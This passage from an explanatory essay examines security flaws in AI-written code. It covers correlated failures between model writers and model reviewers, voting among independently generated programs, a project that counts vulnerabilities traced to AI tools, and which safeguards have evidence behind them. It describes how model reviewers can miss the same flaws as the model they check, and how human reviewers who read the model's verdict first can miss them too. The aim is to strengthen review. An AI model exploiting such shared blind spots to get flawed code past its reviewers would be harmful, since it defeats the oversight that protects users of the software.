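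The covariance is positive if the reviewer misses a larger share of flaws on the tasks where the writer introduces more of them. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and on these the writer introduces a flaw 2 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws. On the hard half, the figures are 38 and 90 percent. The averages are 20 and 50 percent, so a team that assumed independence would expect flaws to get through in 10 percent of tasks, but they actually get through in about 17 percent.

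Ghanem argues that a second model from another company may share the first one's weaknesses, because companies train on much of the same public code. The nine models that wrote Tihanyi and colleagues' C programs, for example, made broadly the same kinds of error. Ghanem also suggests that models used to write, defend and test software will all fail together, but treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured it across the three roles.

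*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote a missile-launch program from one specification. Coding agents wrote 48 versions that passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The programs people wrote in 1986 also failed together more often than chance would predict.

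Still, when three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68 percent of the possible trios never failed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 12 models and 224 programming problems. In that study, voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was below 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model.

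Both experiments measured wrong answers, not security flaws. Voting protects less well against an attacker. Failing on 131 inputs in a million may be acceptable when inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can search for one of those inputs and send it repeatedly.

Model review can still be useful when the reviewer and the writer share training. On SusVibes, the attacker found flaws even though it ran on the same model as the coding agent. A team can measure how much its reviewer's failures depend on its writer's by testing the reviewer on the writer's flaws and on flaws from elsewhere. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the first group by the miss rate on the second, with a ratio of 1 meaning that the reviewer and writer fail independently. If the reviewer misses 60 percent of the writer's flaws and 30 percent of the others, the ratio is 2.

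### Counting flaws in released software

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks publicly recorded vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. The researchers find the change that fixed each flaw and trace the affected lines back to the change that created them. According to the project's description of its method, they then look for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. Finally, they use a language model to assess whether the AI-written change caused the flaw.

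The project found 6 such vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech SSLab counted 78 for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

The researchers had scanned 46,831 advisories by then, but only 24 percent came with a fix to trace, and many AI tools leave no signature. Dividing 78 by 46,831 therefore doesn't give the share of flaws that AI caused. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count of 78 a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that seems to be largely AI-written. It has more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only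 about 20 because most of the traces had been removed.

The count is also a poor way to compare tools, because a tool that signs its changes will appear to cause more flaws than one that doesn't. Of the ten recent cases the project listed in late March, eight carried Claude Code's signature, and five were in OpenClaw. The monthly rise could come from more insecure code, wider use of AI tools, more signatures or more people looking for flaws. The project doesn't measure how much AI-written code exists, so it can't give a flaw rate.

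One OpenClaw plugin had a setting to admit only the users on a list, but an empty list let everyone in. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of mistake in 1975. A scanner that looks for suspicious functions would probably miss it.

### What if generated code becomes training data?

Some of this code will probably end up in the training data of later models. There is evidence that public projects contain vulnerable AI-written code, that developers train models on public projects, and that old versions stay in training collections after someone fixes the code. The effect on later models is conjecture, because neither the Radar nor the studies of training data measured it.

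The arithmetic of sampling suggests that the share of insecure code could rise or fall. If each model trained only on its predecessor's output, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, two rounds would turn a 70 percent share of joined strings into 97 percent, but a 30 percent share into 3 percent. Real training is much less extreme, since it mixes in human code and developers can filter the data or reward secure programs. Generated code could improve the mixture if it were safer than the older code. Filtering by origin would be difficult, however, because developers would face the same missing signatures as the Radar team.

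Something similar can happen within a single session. In Perry and colleagues' study, about a third of prompts closely resembled the assistant's previous answer. These were common among prompts whose output people accepted, but much less common among prompts that led to secure answers. People may have been feeding flaws back to the assistant, but the pattern could also arise if those who relied on it most knew least about security.

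### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Skeptics tend to recommend safeguards that don't rely on a model's judgement. Veracode recommends scanning and Livshits recommends hard constraints on what a model may write. People who expect models to reason well about security have more cause to invest in better training and model reviewers. The safeguards cover different flaws:

| Safeguard | Most useful for | Main gap |
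|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults in libraries | Flaws with the same fix in every program | Rules specific to one application |
| Scanning | Known patterns in large amounts of code | Flaws the tool has no rule for |
| Tests that attack the program | Flaws with a visible effect | Attacks nobody tried |
| Machine-checked proof | Every input, for a stated property | Properties nobody stated |
| Human review | Deciding what the program should allow | Large volumes of code and unfamiliar flaws |
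| Model review | Quick searches of whole projects | False alarms and flaws the writer also overlooks |

The other task in Mousavi and colleagues' study shows how much defaults can matter. The developers had to open a secure connection to a server. Java's library checks by default that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate, and only 3 of the 44 developers replaced that check with one that accepted anything. The library checks that the certificate belongs to the intended server only if the programmer turns that check on, and none of the 44 did. Developers may know one check better than the other, so defaults may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern was the same with and without Copilot, and a library's author could fix the problem for both people and models by turning the second check on by default.

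Scanning generated code takes little effort, but a low count of findings can simply mean that the tools are weak. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, scanned 400 web applications built by two coding agents. Scans of the code and its declared packages reported about 7 problems per application in Python and Node.js but only 0.6 in PHP. One of the PHP tools produced four findings across 60 applications, and no tool checked PHP packages for known flaws.

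In the same experiment, adding a paragraph of security requirements to the prompt cut the scanners' findings by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, and those packages brought more serious known flaws. A team that uses such a prompt therefore has to check the packages and keep them up to date.

A successful attack on the running program is stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a scanner's warning, and agents can use it to repair their code, as they did on SusVibes. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is secure, so critical properties are worth proving when someone can state them precisely.

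Human review works best when the reviewer knows what to look for. Mousavi and colleagues rejected automated tools for their assessment because one respected scanner missed the relevant mistakes in the connection task and no tool existed for OAuth. Instead, two security researchers checked every program against a list of known mistakes and agreed almost perfectly, while the programs' authors seldom noticed a problem. But the agents in Andročec's experiment took a median of about three minutes to build an application, far less time than a person would need to review one. Ghanem warns that reviewers who read a model's verdict first may overlook the same problems the model did, and recommends that they form their own judgement beforehand.

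For the balance lookup, both sides would probably give much the same advice today. The team should use a library that keeps names out of the command, write down who may see which balance, and test whether one customer can read another's. They would disagree about whether a model could eventually replace the person who reviews the permission checks. If the skeptics' strong claim is true, no amount of progress would justify the replacement. If models are only unreliable, the team could compare how often a model and a human reviewer miss flaws or raise false alarms on the kind of code the team writes, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.
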